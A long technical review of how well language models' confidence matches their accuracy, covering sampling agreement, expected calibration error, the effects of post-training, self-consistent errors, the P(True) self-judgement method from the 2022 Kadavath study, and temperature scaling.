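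This result depends on the convenient assumption of a uniform spread. If the model's true agreement were always either 0 or 1, the ECE would be zero with three probes or a hundred. If true agreement and accuracy were 0.7 on every question, all the variation in the scores would be noise, and the ECE with ten probes would be 0.11, more than twice the figure for a uniform spread.

Under the uniform assumption, reporting (k + 1)/(K + 2) instead of k/K removes the error. *Double-Calibration* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to a different quantity, the share of correct answers among a few candidates from a database of facts. It uses the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure to the count, so three out of three becomes 0.875 instead of 1. For a fixed K, neither adjustment changes how the answers rank.

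Experiments show the same diminishing returns. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Lyu and colleagues found that Brier scores improved with more samples on three of four datasets. Three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and the scores usually levelled off after 15 to 20. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five, ten and twenty samples and also found that the gains eventually stop, because more sampling can't correct a mismatch between a model's agreement and its accuracy. In one of its tests, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 to 0.141 as the number of samples rose from five to twenty.

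A large ECE therefore needs another explanation. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, asked models questions about medical images and sampled twenty answers to each. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average agreement of 0.95, an accuracy of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.31. Sampling noise at K = 20 accounts for little of that ECE, which arose mostly because the model repeated the same wrong answer to a question.

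### Why the most common answer scores too high

The calculation above scores an anchor chosen without regard to how often it appears among the samples. Scoring the most common answer instead adds a selection effect, because that answer has usually appeared somewhat more often than its underlying probability would predict.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, so each has a true agreement of 0.5. Ten samples split evenly only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise one answer appears six or more times. Averaged over all possible splits, the more common answer's share is 0.62. If one of the two answers is correct, the more common answer is right half the time, so the score is overconfident by 0.12 on average. The average share is 0.75 with three samples and 0.54 with a hundred.

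*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse and works out its size. The excess is about 0.4/√K for a two-way tie and shrinks exponentially as the true gap between the top two answers widens, so it hardly matters on easy questions.

The remedy is to choose the answer with one batch of samples and measure its share in a second batch. Because the second batch played no part in the choice, this share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model produces the chosen answer. If the model is evenly split between two answers, the share averages 0.5. The method changes the confidence but not the answer returned. It requires more sampling, so using ten samples to choose and ten to score takes twenty in total.

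Wang and colleagues prove that the held-out score has a lower calibration error on hard questions, where the top two answers are close. The held-out score is lower on average, so it should help when the ordinary score is overconfident. It would increase calibration error where the most common answer is right more often than its share of the samples implies.

The most common answer in a small sample may also not be the one the model is most likely to give. Canberra leads Sydney seven votes to two, but if the model were equally likely to give either answer, nine samples would split at least that unevenly about 18 percent of the time. Li and colleagues propose trusting the top answer only if its lead, as a share of the K samples, is at least 1.16/√K, which is 0.37 for ten samples. This threshold is probably too low, because they treat the counts for the top two answers as independent, even though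 a sample that goes to one can't go to the other. When two answers take all the samples, correcting for this raises the threshold to 1.64/√K, or 0.52 for ten samples.

### Tests with fifty or a hundred samples

OpenAI ran an early test with enough samples to make most of this noise small. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. They asked four models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by string matching and kept only each model's most frequent answer to each question. They then sorted these answers by frequency into 30 bins with equal numbers of answers and plotted the accuracy of each bin.

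Accuracy rose with answer frequency for all four models. The curve for o1-preview was close to the diagonal, and the larger models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, were better calibrated than o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Wei and colleagues also plotted accuracy against stated confidence, in 15 equal-width bins. Those curves were well below the diagonal, so the models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage.

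Some features of the test affect how far to trust the frequency curves. About a third of the answers are dates, which a model can write in several ways, and string matching would count each way as a different answer. That lowers the frequencies and could make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. Selecting for a model's mistakes lowers its accuracy, and may well lower it more than its agreement, which would make the model look more overconfident. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3 percent of the questions have faulty reference answers, so even a perfect model's measured accuracy would fall slightly below its agreement at the top of the curve.

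These models are now two years old, and later studies have repeated the test more carefully. Nakkiran and colleagues used four datasets, including SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and used a language model to group them. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered without written reasoning were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

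In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared agreement among sampled answers with stated confidence in commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families. They used three sets of open-ended questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. A language model grouped the answers by meaning. The held-out agreement score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for the large majority of combinations of model and question set.

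## Why should agreement match accuracy, and when does it fail to?

Nearly all the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, though nothing in pre-training obviously makes a model's answers calibrated. Next-token training doesn't measure how often the model would repeat an answer, or whether the answers it repeats most are most often right.

When an answer is one token long, agreement among samples is an estimate of that token's probability. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.7 on a multiple-choice question, about 70 percent of its samples at a temperature of 1 will be B. Agreement on open questions is harder to explain, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and no single token's probability is the probability of the answer.

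Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation of how next-token training leads to calibrated answers. They prove some steps and argue for the others.

### From wordings to answers

They start by grouping all the texts a model could write according to what each one means. The probability of an answer is the total probability of the texts that express it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(text | question), summed over all texts that give that answer

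Using agreement as a measure of confidence treats the model as a classifier with one class per answer. The model doesn't output the class probabilities directly, but the share of samples that give the most common answer estimates the largest one.

The theory covers only the calibration of that top answer. It gives no reason to expect base models to meet the much stronger requirement of calibrating the probabilities of all the answers at once.

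### Why training should remove miscalibration

Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that, over a large set of questions, the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60 percent of the time. The part of the loss that depends on whether the top answer is right averages

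−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model scaled down every wording of its top answer until they added up to 0.6, that part of the loss would fall to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The model can make this gain by putting less probability on its top answer to every question, without identifying which questions it gets wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The result holds for any rule for grouping answers.

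They also prove a version for imperfect calibration. With cross-entropy, this version implies that a model with a calibration error of e could lower its loss by at least 2e² per question. An error of 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the loss, close to the 0.023 in the example. An error of 0.02 may add as little as 0.0008, so training puts very little pressure on small errors.

The next step in the argument is the assumption that pre-training has already found any easily learned adjustment that would lower the model's loss. An earlier theorem about slightly larger networks gives this some support, but nobody has proved it for real language models. The assumption also helps explain why image classifiers are more often overconfident than language models. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on held-out data has started to rise, whereas developers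 of language models watch that loss and stop before it rises.

### The model has to foresee its answer

A language model can't turn down "Canberra" as a whole, because it produces one token at a time. It has to spread the adjustment over the tokens, beginning with the first. Suppose that a model answers Canberra 70 percent of the time and Sydney 30 percent, and that the 0.7 ought to be 0.6. The proof gives the exact change. Multiply each token's probability by 1 − 0.357g, where g is the chance that the answer will turn out to be Canberra once that token is in place, then rescale the results to add up to one. (The 0.357 is specific to a move from 0.7 to 0.6.)

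| First token | Probability before | Chance of ending at Canberra (g) | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The word "The" can begin a sentence that names either city. To find its multiplier, the model needs an internal estimate, before it names a city, that it will say Canberra 70 percent of the time.

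Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has these running probabilities available, a small extra circuit is enough to make the adjustment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that circuit. Their overall claim is therefore a heuristic: a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This prediction doesn't require the correct answer, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key.

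The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that answers are sampled at a temperature of 1, because the training loss is computed from the model's probabilities at that temperature.

### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because this training doesn't minimize cross-entropy. Chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can also break calibration, because a model that needs several lines of algebra to reach a result usually can't predict the result beforehand.

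Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions on trivia, on SimpleQA and on two mathematics datasets: GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level. They used up to 10,000 questions from each and put five worked examples in every prompt. The models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with written reasoning. The table gives the smooth ECE, with a fixed width of 0.05, for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2:

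| Model and style of answer | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, written reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, written reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The base models that answered directly had very low calibration errors, whether they wrote a few words or a sentence. The errors above 0.9 look suspicious, because calibration error can only be that high if a model gives the same answer almost every time and is almost always wrong. Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when told to give a short answer, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the ones they kept may not be typical.

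Size had no clear effect on the calibration of base models that answered directly, and even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model that knows little can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found a related pattern during the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. Its calibration error levelled off early while its accuracy kept rising. On factual text, however, larger Pythia models were better calibrated. The study measured the probability of a single token rather than agreement between whole answers, which may explain the different result.

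With written reasoning, the base models were underconfident. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60 percent of its attempts and its mistakes are spread over many wrong answers. With fifty samples, the right answer is the most common one almost every time, so accuracy is close to 1 while agreement is only 0.6. This is roughly what happened on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality.

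Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the foresight condition directly. They sampled fifty answers to each GSM8K question from each of five Qwen2.5 base models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Then they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, to predict those answers from the question alone. The model was well calibrated when the adapter's predictions came close to its real distribution of answers, and usually poorly calibrated when they didn't.

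That result fits the theory, but it rests on only fifteen combinations of model and answer style. Nearly all the poorly calibrated ones involved written reasoning, so any other difference between reasoning and direct answers could produce the same pattern. The smallest model answering in full sentences is stronger evidence, because it had both poor foresight and poor calibration without any reasoning.

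### Which part of post-training does the damage

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published calibration curves for the pre-trained and post-trained models on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The pre-trained model's curve was close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and the post-trained model's was much further away. OpenAI plotted the probabilities of the option letters, which agreement among answers sampled at a temperature of 1 would approach as the number of samples grew. The plots didn't separate the effects of different stages of post-training.

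Newer models show the same change. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions, again using option probabilities on MMLU. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' average rose to 0.22 when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's, so the chat format accounts for only a small part of the change. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worst, with its ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.42.

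The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that direct preference optimization (DPO), rather than supervised instruction tuning, harms calibration. Supervised tuning still minimizes cross-entropy, but DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, does not. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised tuning, and one after supervised tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

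Zhu and colleagues found almost the opposite. Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then caused no significant further harm. In RLHF, a reward model trained on ranked replies scores the model's output; here GPT-4 ranked the replies. Among the instruction datasets, Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples, did the most damage. Human-written instructions did less. Calibration generally got worse with longer training, but training only LoRA weights largely prevented the damage.

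The two findings can be reconciled. Cross-entropy training calibrates a model to the text it trains on. Three passes through a small, repetitive dataset can raise the loss on other text, and then the theorem gives no reason to expect calibration on trivia or MMLU. In the RLHF test, Zhu and colleagues trained only LoRA weights and started from a model that instruction tuning had already damaged. Their results are good evidence that supervised tuning can harm calibration, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless.

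Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions on identifying the intent of a user's request. Tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in five pairs and lowered it in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. The confidence measure was approximate, and the prompts included no worked examples, which may have put the base models at a disadvantage.

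### How rewarding an answer inflates agreement

Suppose that, on some set of questions, answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B the other 40 percent, and the model can't tell which questions are which. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose that developers reward the model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability q, its average reward is

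0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward keeps rising until the model answers A every time. Answer A is still right on 60 percent of the questions, but agreement has gone from 0.6 to 1.

Developers usually limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. With the standard penalty, of strength β, the best strategy is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(average reward/β), then rescale the results to sum to 1. In the example, a β of 0.1 raises A's share from 0.6 to 0.92. A larger β would keep it closer to 0.6.

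Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite related work that calls this concentration "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences leads the model to neglect alternative answers that might be correct. They also cite evidence that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not the replies are right. That bias probably affects stated confidence more than agreement.

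Much of the damage to calibration is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues corrected the calibration of a model trained with RLHF by raising the temperature. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead reduced a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024 through further fine-tuning aimed at calibration.

Concentrating the answers can improve calibration if agreement was too low. In the Qwen3 results, calibration error with written reasoning was lower after post-training than before, because the base models were underconfident and the post-trained models were overconfident by a smaller amount.

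### Errors that every sample repeats

Even a perfect predictor of text would learn the mistakes in that text. If nine out of ten documents on a subject repeat a myth, such a model will repeat it in about nine samples out of ten. Its confidence of 0.9 is calibrated as a prediction of what people write, but badly wrong as a prediction of the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory, because those questions don't meet its assumption about the training text.

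More samples can't fix this, because the misconception is in the probabilities behind every draw.

Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly on 100 questions. Every sample gives the same wrong answer on 20 questions and the same correct answer on another 40. On each of the remaining 40, the most common answer makes up 70 percent of the samples, and it is correct for 28 of those questions.

| Agreement | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
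|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.20, which equals the share of questions that the model answered unanimously but wrongly. Unanimous answers have the maximum score of 1, so none of them can be underconfident and offset these errors. They are also slightly less accurate than the divided answers, and the AUROC is 0.48, just below chance.

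The table assumes unlimited samples. With a limited number, noise in the scores of the 40 divided answers adds to the error. Scoring each top answer on fresh samples gives an expected ECE, over many questions in these proportions, of 0.27 with five samples, 0.24 with ten and 0.21 with a hundred, and never below 0.20.

Unanimous errors like these occur in real models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if fifteen answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as it. They counted such errors in nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. As models improve, agreement may therefore miss a growing share of their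 remaining errors.

They also tested how well several scores separate these self-consistent errors from correct answers. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. This is almost inevitable, because samples that all agree have the lowest possible spread whether they are right or wrong. On errors where the samples disagreed, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. P(True) did somewhat better on the self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, so self-judgement can sometimes detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

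The cause of these errors is still uncertain. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, different models should often make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is much larger, though, so it may have answered more of those questions correctly. Post-training or the low sampling temperature could also have turned some divided answers into unanimous ones.

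The small overlap makes a second model useful as a check. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to detect wrong answers. It had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in science questions. Adding a classifier that used Llama 3.1 70B's activations as it processed the same answers raised the AUROC to 0.879.

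## How well did models judge their own answers in the 2022 Kadavath study?

Sampling agreement can't detect an error that a model repeats in every sample, but P(True) sometimes can. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. They built up to it by starting with multiple-choice questions, then asking models whether a supplied answer was true, and finally having models judge their own sampled answers.

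Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They used base models except in one quick experiment with reinforcement learning. Many of the prompts were few-shot, meaning they opened with worked examples, which the researchers picked at random from the test set.

### Choosing among lettered options

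Each multiple-choice prompt gave a question with lettered options and had the model answer with a letter. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on BIG-bench, a very large collaborative collection of tests. They were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for the models. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt included five worked examples.

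Models were better calibrated when the answer options were lettered than in BIG-bench's default format, which has no letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. A letter is a single token, whereas the probability of a written answer is divided among its different wordings.

Nakkiran and colleagues later found no such effect of size when base models answered freely, possibly because lettered questions also require matching an option's content to its label, a skill the small models of 2022 may have lacked. More recent small models seem to have it. In 2026 MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3 had an ECE of 0.043 with 4 billion parameters and 0.040 with 30 billion. Of the two Gemma 3 base models, the smaller was better calibrated.

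### When none of the options is right

A model can do well on multiple choice by working out which option is best, without knowing whether that option is correct. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above".

When "none of the above" replaced the last option in MMLU questions, accuracy dropped sharply and the calibration of that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and twenty worked examples didn't fix this. Some questions stop making sense after the replacement, such as those that ask for the best of several imperfect answers, but the researchers judged that the vast majority still made sense.

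Later models have only partly overcome this. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), fine-tuning raised accuracy on such questions to 57.7 percent, still far below the models' accuracy on standard questions. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with every correct choice removed. When the remaining choices were random wrong ones, the models picked "none of the above" 93 to 100 percent of the time. On lists from ECtHR, a legal dataset, that kept each example's own, more plausible wrong choices, they picked it only 7 to 37 percent of the time.

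The same experiment shows that confidence in the best option can mislead. When the ECtHR lists had no "none of the above" choice, every pick was wrong, yet the models' average confidence in their picks was 0.83 to 0.87.

### True or False, one answer at a time

Kadavath and colleagues' next step was to remove the comparison. From each multiple-choice question they took the correct option and one random wrong option, and asked about each in a separate prompt. In outline, it looked like this:

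```
Question: [the question]
Proposed Answer: [one answer]
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The next token should be one of the two letters, and P(True) comes from the probabilities that the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)". Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, write out the calculation for their own version of the test:

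P(True) = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) )

If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.72 and "(B)" 0.18, with the rest going to other tokens, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Calculating P(True) takes one pass through the model and, unlike a sampled verdict score, involves no random draw.

On BIG-bench, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Results on MMLU were similar. The test was fairly easy, however, because half of the proposed answers were correct by design and many of the randomly chosen wrong options were probably easy to reject.

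Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a harder version on MMLU, asking about each of the four options in turn. P(True) had an average ECE of 0.10 for six base models and 0.29 for their instruction-tuned versions in the usual chat format. The 4-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 had the lowest ECE, at 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as it would get by assigning 0.25 to every option, since one in four is correct. Its P(True) was therefore calibrated but nearly useless for telling right options from wrong ones. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) was well calibrated and also distinguished right options from wrong ones.

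### Judging its own samples

For the main experiment, the models wrote the proposed answers themselves. The procedure had four steps:

1. Sample an answer to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Insert it into the True/False prompt as the proposed answer.
3. Read P(True) from the probabilities of the two letters.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong, and compare the mark with P(True).

The study used five datasets. TriviaQA, simple arithmetic and Lambada, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage, need only short answers. GSM8K needs a worked solution to a word problem, and HumanEval needs a working Python function. For these two, the model judged the whole solution.

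The study calls one set of these results zero-shot, although the prompt contained six worked examples. The researchers wrote the examples by hand and used the same six for every dataset, so "zero-shot" here means that no examples came from the task itself. They used the first prompt they tried and did not try to improve it.

With that prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model generally gave correct answers a noticeably higher P(True) than wrong ones, but these probabilities were badly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 0.5, and nearly every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5 whether it was right or not. Calibration improved with model size on most datasets but remained poor.

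Models found their own answers harder to judge than answers from the multiple-choice sets. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers tend to lie near the limit of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it would seldom write something it could easily recognize as wrong. They also suggest that the model may be overconfident about its own work. When they had models of every size judge answers from every other size, the smallest models' answers were always the easiest to judge, which supports the first explanation.

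In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in a newer model, Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 75.5 percent of a set of TriviaQA questions correctly. When asked yes or no whether its own answers were correct, it said yes to 98 percent of the correct ones and 68 percent of the wrong ones. Keeping only the answers it endorsed would raise accuracy to about 82 percent. The model was much better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, especially those unrelated to the question.

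There is also good evidence for overconfidence. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, a base model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. A chat model can tell from the chat template, which labels each message as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the same answers in the model's message and in the user's. On MMLU, P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the ECE was 0.10 higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with an ECE 0.08 higher. Because the answers were identical, their difficulty can't explain the gap.

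Anyone asking a chat model to check its answer can easily avoid this problem by pasting the answer into a user message and asking about it as if it came from somewhere else.

### Twenty examples mostly repair the scale

Calibration improved a great deal when the prompt contained twenty examples from the same dataset, but AUROC improved much less. The examples seem mainly to have shifted the models' probabilities to more accurate levels, and only slightly to have improved how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

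Scores bunched near 0.5 can still rank answers well. If answers with a P(True) of 0.55 are right 90 percent of the time and those with 0.45 are right 20 percent of the time, changing the scores to 0.90 and 0.20 would calibrate them without changing the AUROC.

Someone has to supply correct verdicts for the twenty examples, so the well-calibrated version of P(True) in the 2022 study depends on having some answers from the same kind of task already marked right or wrong. Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require marked answers, although anyone who has them could also use them to recalibrate agreement.

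### Showing the model its other answers

Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, before asking whether one of them was True or False. The prompt listed the five answers as brainstormed ideas.

Showing the model five sampled answers significantly improved self-judgement on the three short-answer datasets and helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Five short answers are easier to compare than five programs, which may look different but do the same thing. Prompts with twenty examples and the five samples gave the best Brier scores on every dataset. But on GSM8K and HumanEval, the six handwritten examples seemed to work better than the twenty when measured by the accuracy of answers with a P(True) above 0.5.

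The researchers compare this method to self-consistency, except that they show the model the samples instead of counting them. The model may still rely on how often an answer appears. In the handwritten prompt, the proposed answer appears three times among the five brainstormed ideas in all three examples labelled True, and only once in all three labelled False. For example, "37" appears three times for 33 + 4 and is labelled True, while "James Monroe" appears once for the third president and is labelled False. A model could therefore label all six examples correctly by checking whether the proposed answer is repeated, without knowing any arithmetic or history.

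This version of P(True) isn't independent of agreement. If the model relies on repetition, its judgement should have the same weakness as agreement, because five copies of one mistake would make that mistake look more believable. The study didn't test whether this happens.

Kapikiran and colleagues sampled up to four distinct answers from a model, listed them with "none of the above" as an extra option, and treated the probability of that option as a sign of doubt. The model still had to return one of its real answers. Adding the option to two scoring methods improved the AUROC in eleven of twelve comparisons. The 2022 models hardly ever chose this option when they should have, but its probability can apparently still be informative as a score.

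### Do larger models judge themselves better?

The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This gap in accuracy grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that self-judgement improves faster than the ability to answer, which fits the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

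That growing difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many answers are right to begin with. Imagine a judge that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, whoever wrote them:

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Although the judge is equally good in every row, it adds 6 points for a model that is almost always wrong and 39 points for one that is right half the time. The small models in the study got nearly every question wrong on some datasets.

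Low accuracy can also make the ECE and the Brier score misleadingly good, since a model that is almost always wrong can do well on both by reporting a P(True) of 0 every time. Kadavath and colleagues warn that some of their small models look well calibrated on GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic for this reason, and that Brier scores on these tasks don't show the expected improvement with model size.

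The experiment in which models judged each other's answers is better evidence. When judging the same answers, larger models had a higher AUROC. They were also better at judging their own answers, even though a larger model's answers are harder to judge than a small model's.

Newer models don't show a clear trend with size. Kapikiran and colleagues measured P(True) on five of them, ranging from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1. On open answers to MMLU questions, GPT-4.1 was right 56 percent of the time and Ministral 35 percent, but Ministral had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.62. Their AUROCs were nearly equal on medical exam questions, and GPT-4.1's was much higher on TruthfulQA, 0.71 against 0.57. The five models differ in developer and training as well as size. The study doesn't report ECE. Its results suggest that the 2022 finding, which came from four models with the same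 design and training data, shouldn't be assumed to hold for all models.

### Softening an RLHF model's probabilities

Only one experiment tested post-trained models. It used RLHF models that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless. Their calibration curves looked very bad and showed far too much confidence.

The researchers then recomputed the models' probabilities at a temperature of 2.5. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.98, the difference between the logits is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. Dividing by 2.5 reduces the difference to 1.6, and the probability becomes 0.83. A probability of 0.999 becomes 0.94, and 0.5 does not change. The same temperature largely corrected the calibration on three separate sets of questions.

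This suggested that RLHF had sharpened the models' probabilities without destroying the information in them. An earlier Anthropic study had found a similar pattern in gender bias, where an RLHF model scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo. A single temperature can reverse only an even sharpening. Dividing the logits by it doesn't change their order, so if training has moved a wrong option above the right one, the wrong option stays on top.

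Later researchers have confirmed that the correction can work if they fit the temperature to the right questions. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used marked answers to fit a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. This reduced the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 0.24 to 0.10. They reduced it to 0.09 without marked answers by choosing the temperature that brought the model's probabilities closest to the base model's on questions where both models chose the same option.

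Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, compared temperatures fitted on similar questions with temperatures fitted on different data. The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions for four models that developers had trained on human preferences:

| Model | No correction | Temperature from different data | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
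| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Two of the four models were worse calibrated with a temperature tuned on different data than with no adjustment. Anthropic's single temperature of 2.5 worked on three sets of questions, but that looks more like luck with those particular models than a sign that the same value would work on others.

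### What the study did with repeated samples

Kadavath and colleagues sampled many answers but never measured the calibration of agreement among them as a confidence score. Without an ECE for agreement, their study can't show whether agreement or P(True) is better calibrated.

The nearest thing to an agreement score is an entropy test in an appendix. The hypothesis was that a model that knows an answer will keep giving it, while a model that doesn't will make up something different each time. For each question, the researchers drew 200 answers at a temperature of 1 and averaged the negative logarithm of each answer's probability:

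H = average of −log P(answer | question)

Low entropy means the model keeps producing the same text. On TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model's entropy was lower on average for questions it answered correctly. On HumanEval, a larger share of programs worked for problems with lower entropy.

As the models grew, however, entropy became a worse guide on HumanEval. Larger models solved harder problems, often in several ways. A model that is equally likely to write any of twenty correct programs has an entropy of 3.0, higher than the zero of a model that writes the same faulty program every time. The researchers also put thirty samples into one prompt and measured how well the model could predict the text, because they expected varied answers to be harder to predict. On HumanEval, this measure too got worse as the models grew. The researchers concluded that entropy isn't a robust sign of whether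 a model knows an answer.

The problem with measuring agreement on code is comparing programs by their text. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared them by what they do. For each problem, the study took one program from each of five models, sampled ten more, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether two programs would always produce the same output. On a large set of Python problems, the share of the ten that matched the original had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87, so agreement can evidently work on code with a suitable rule for deciding when two answers are the same.

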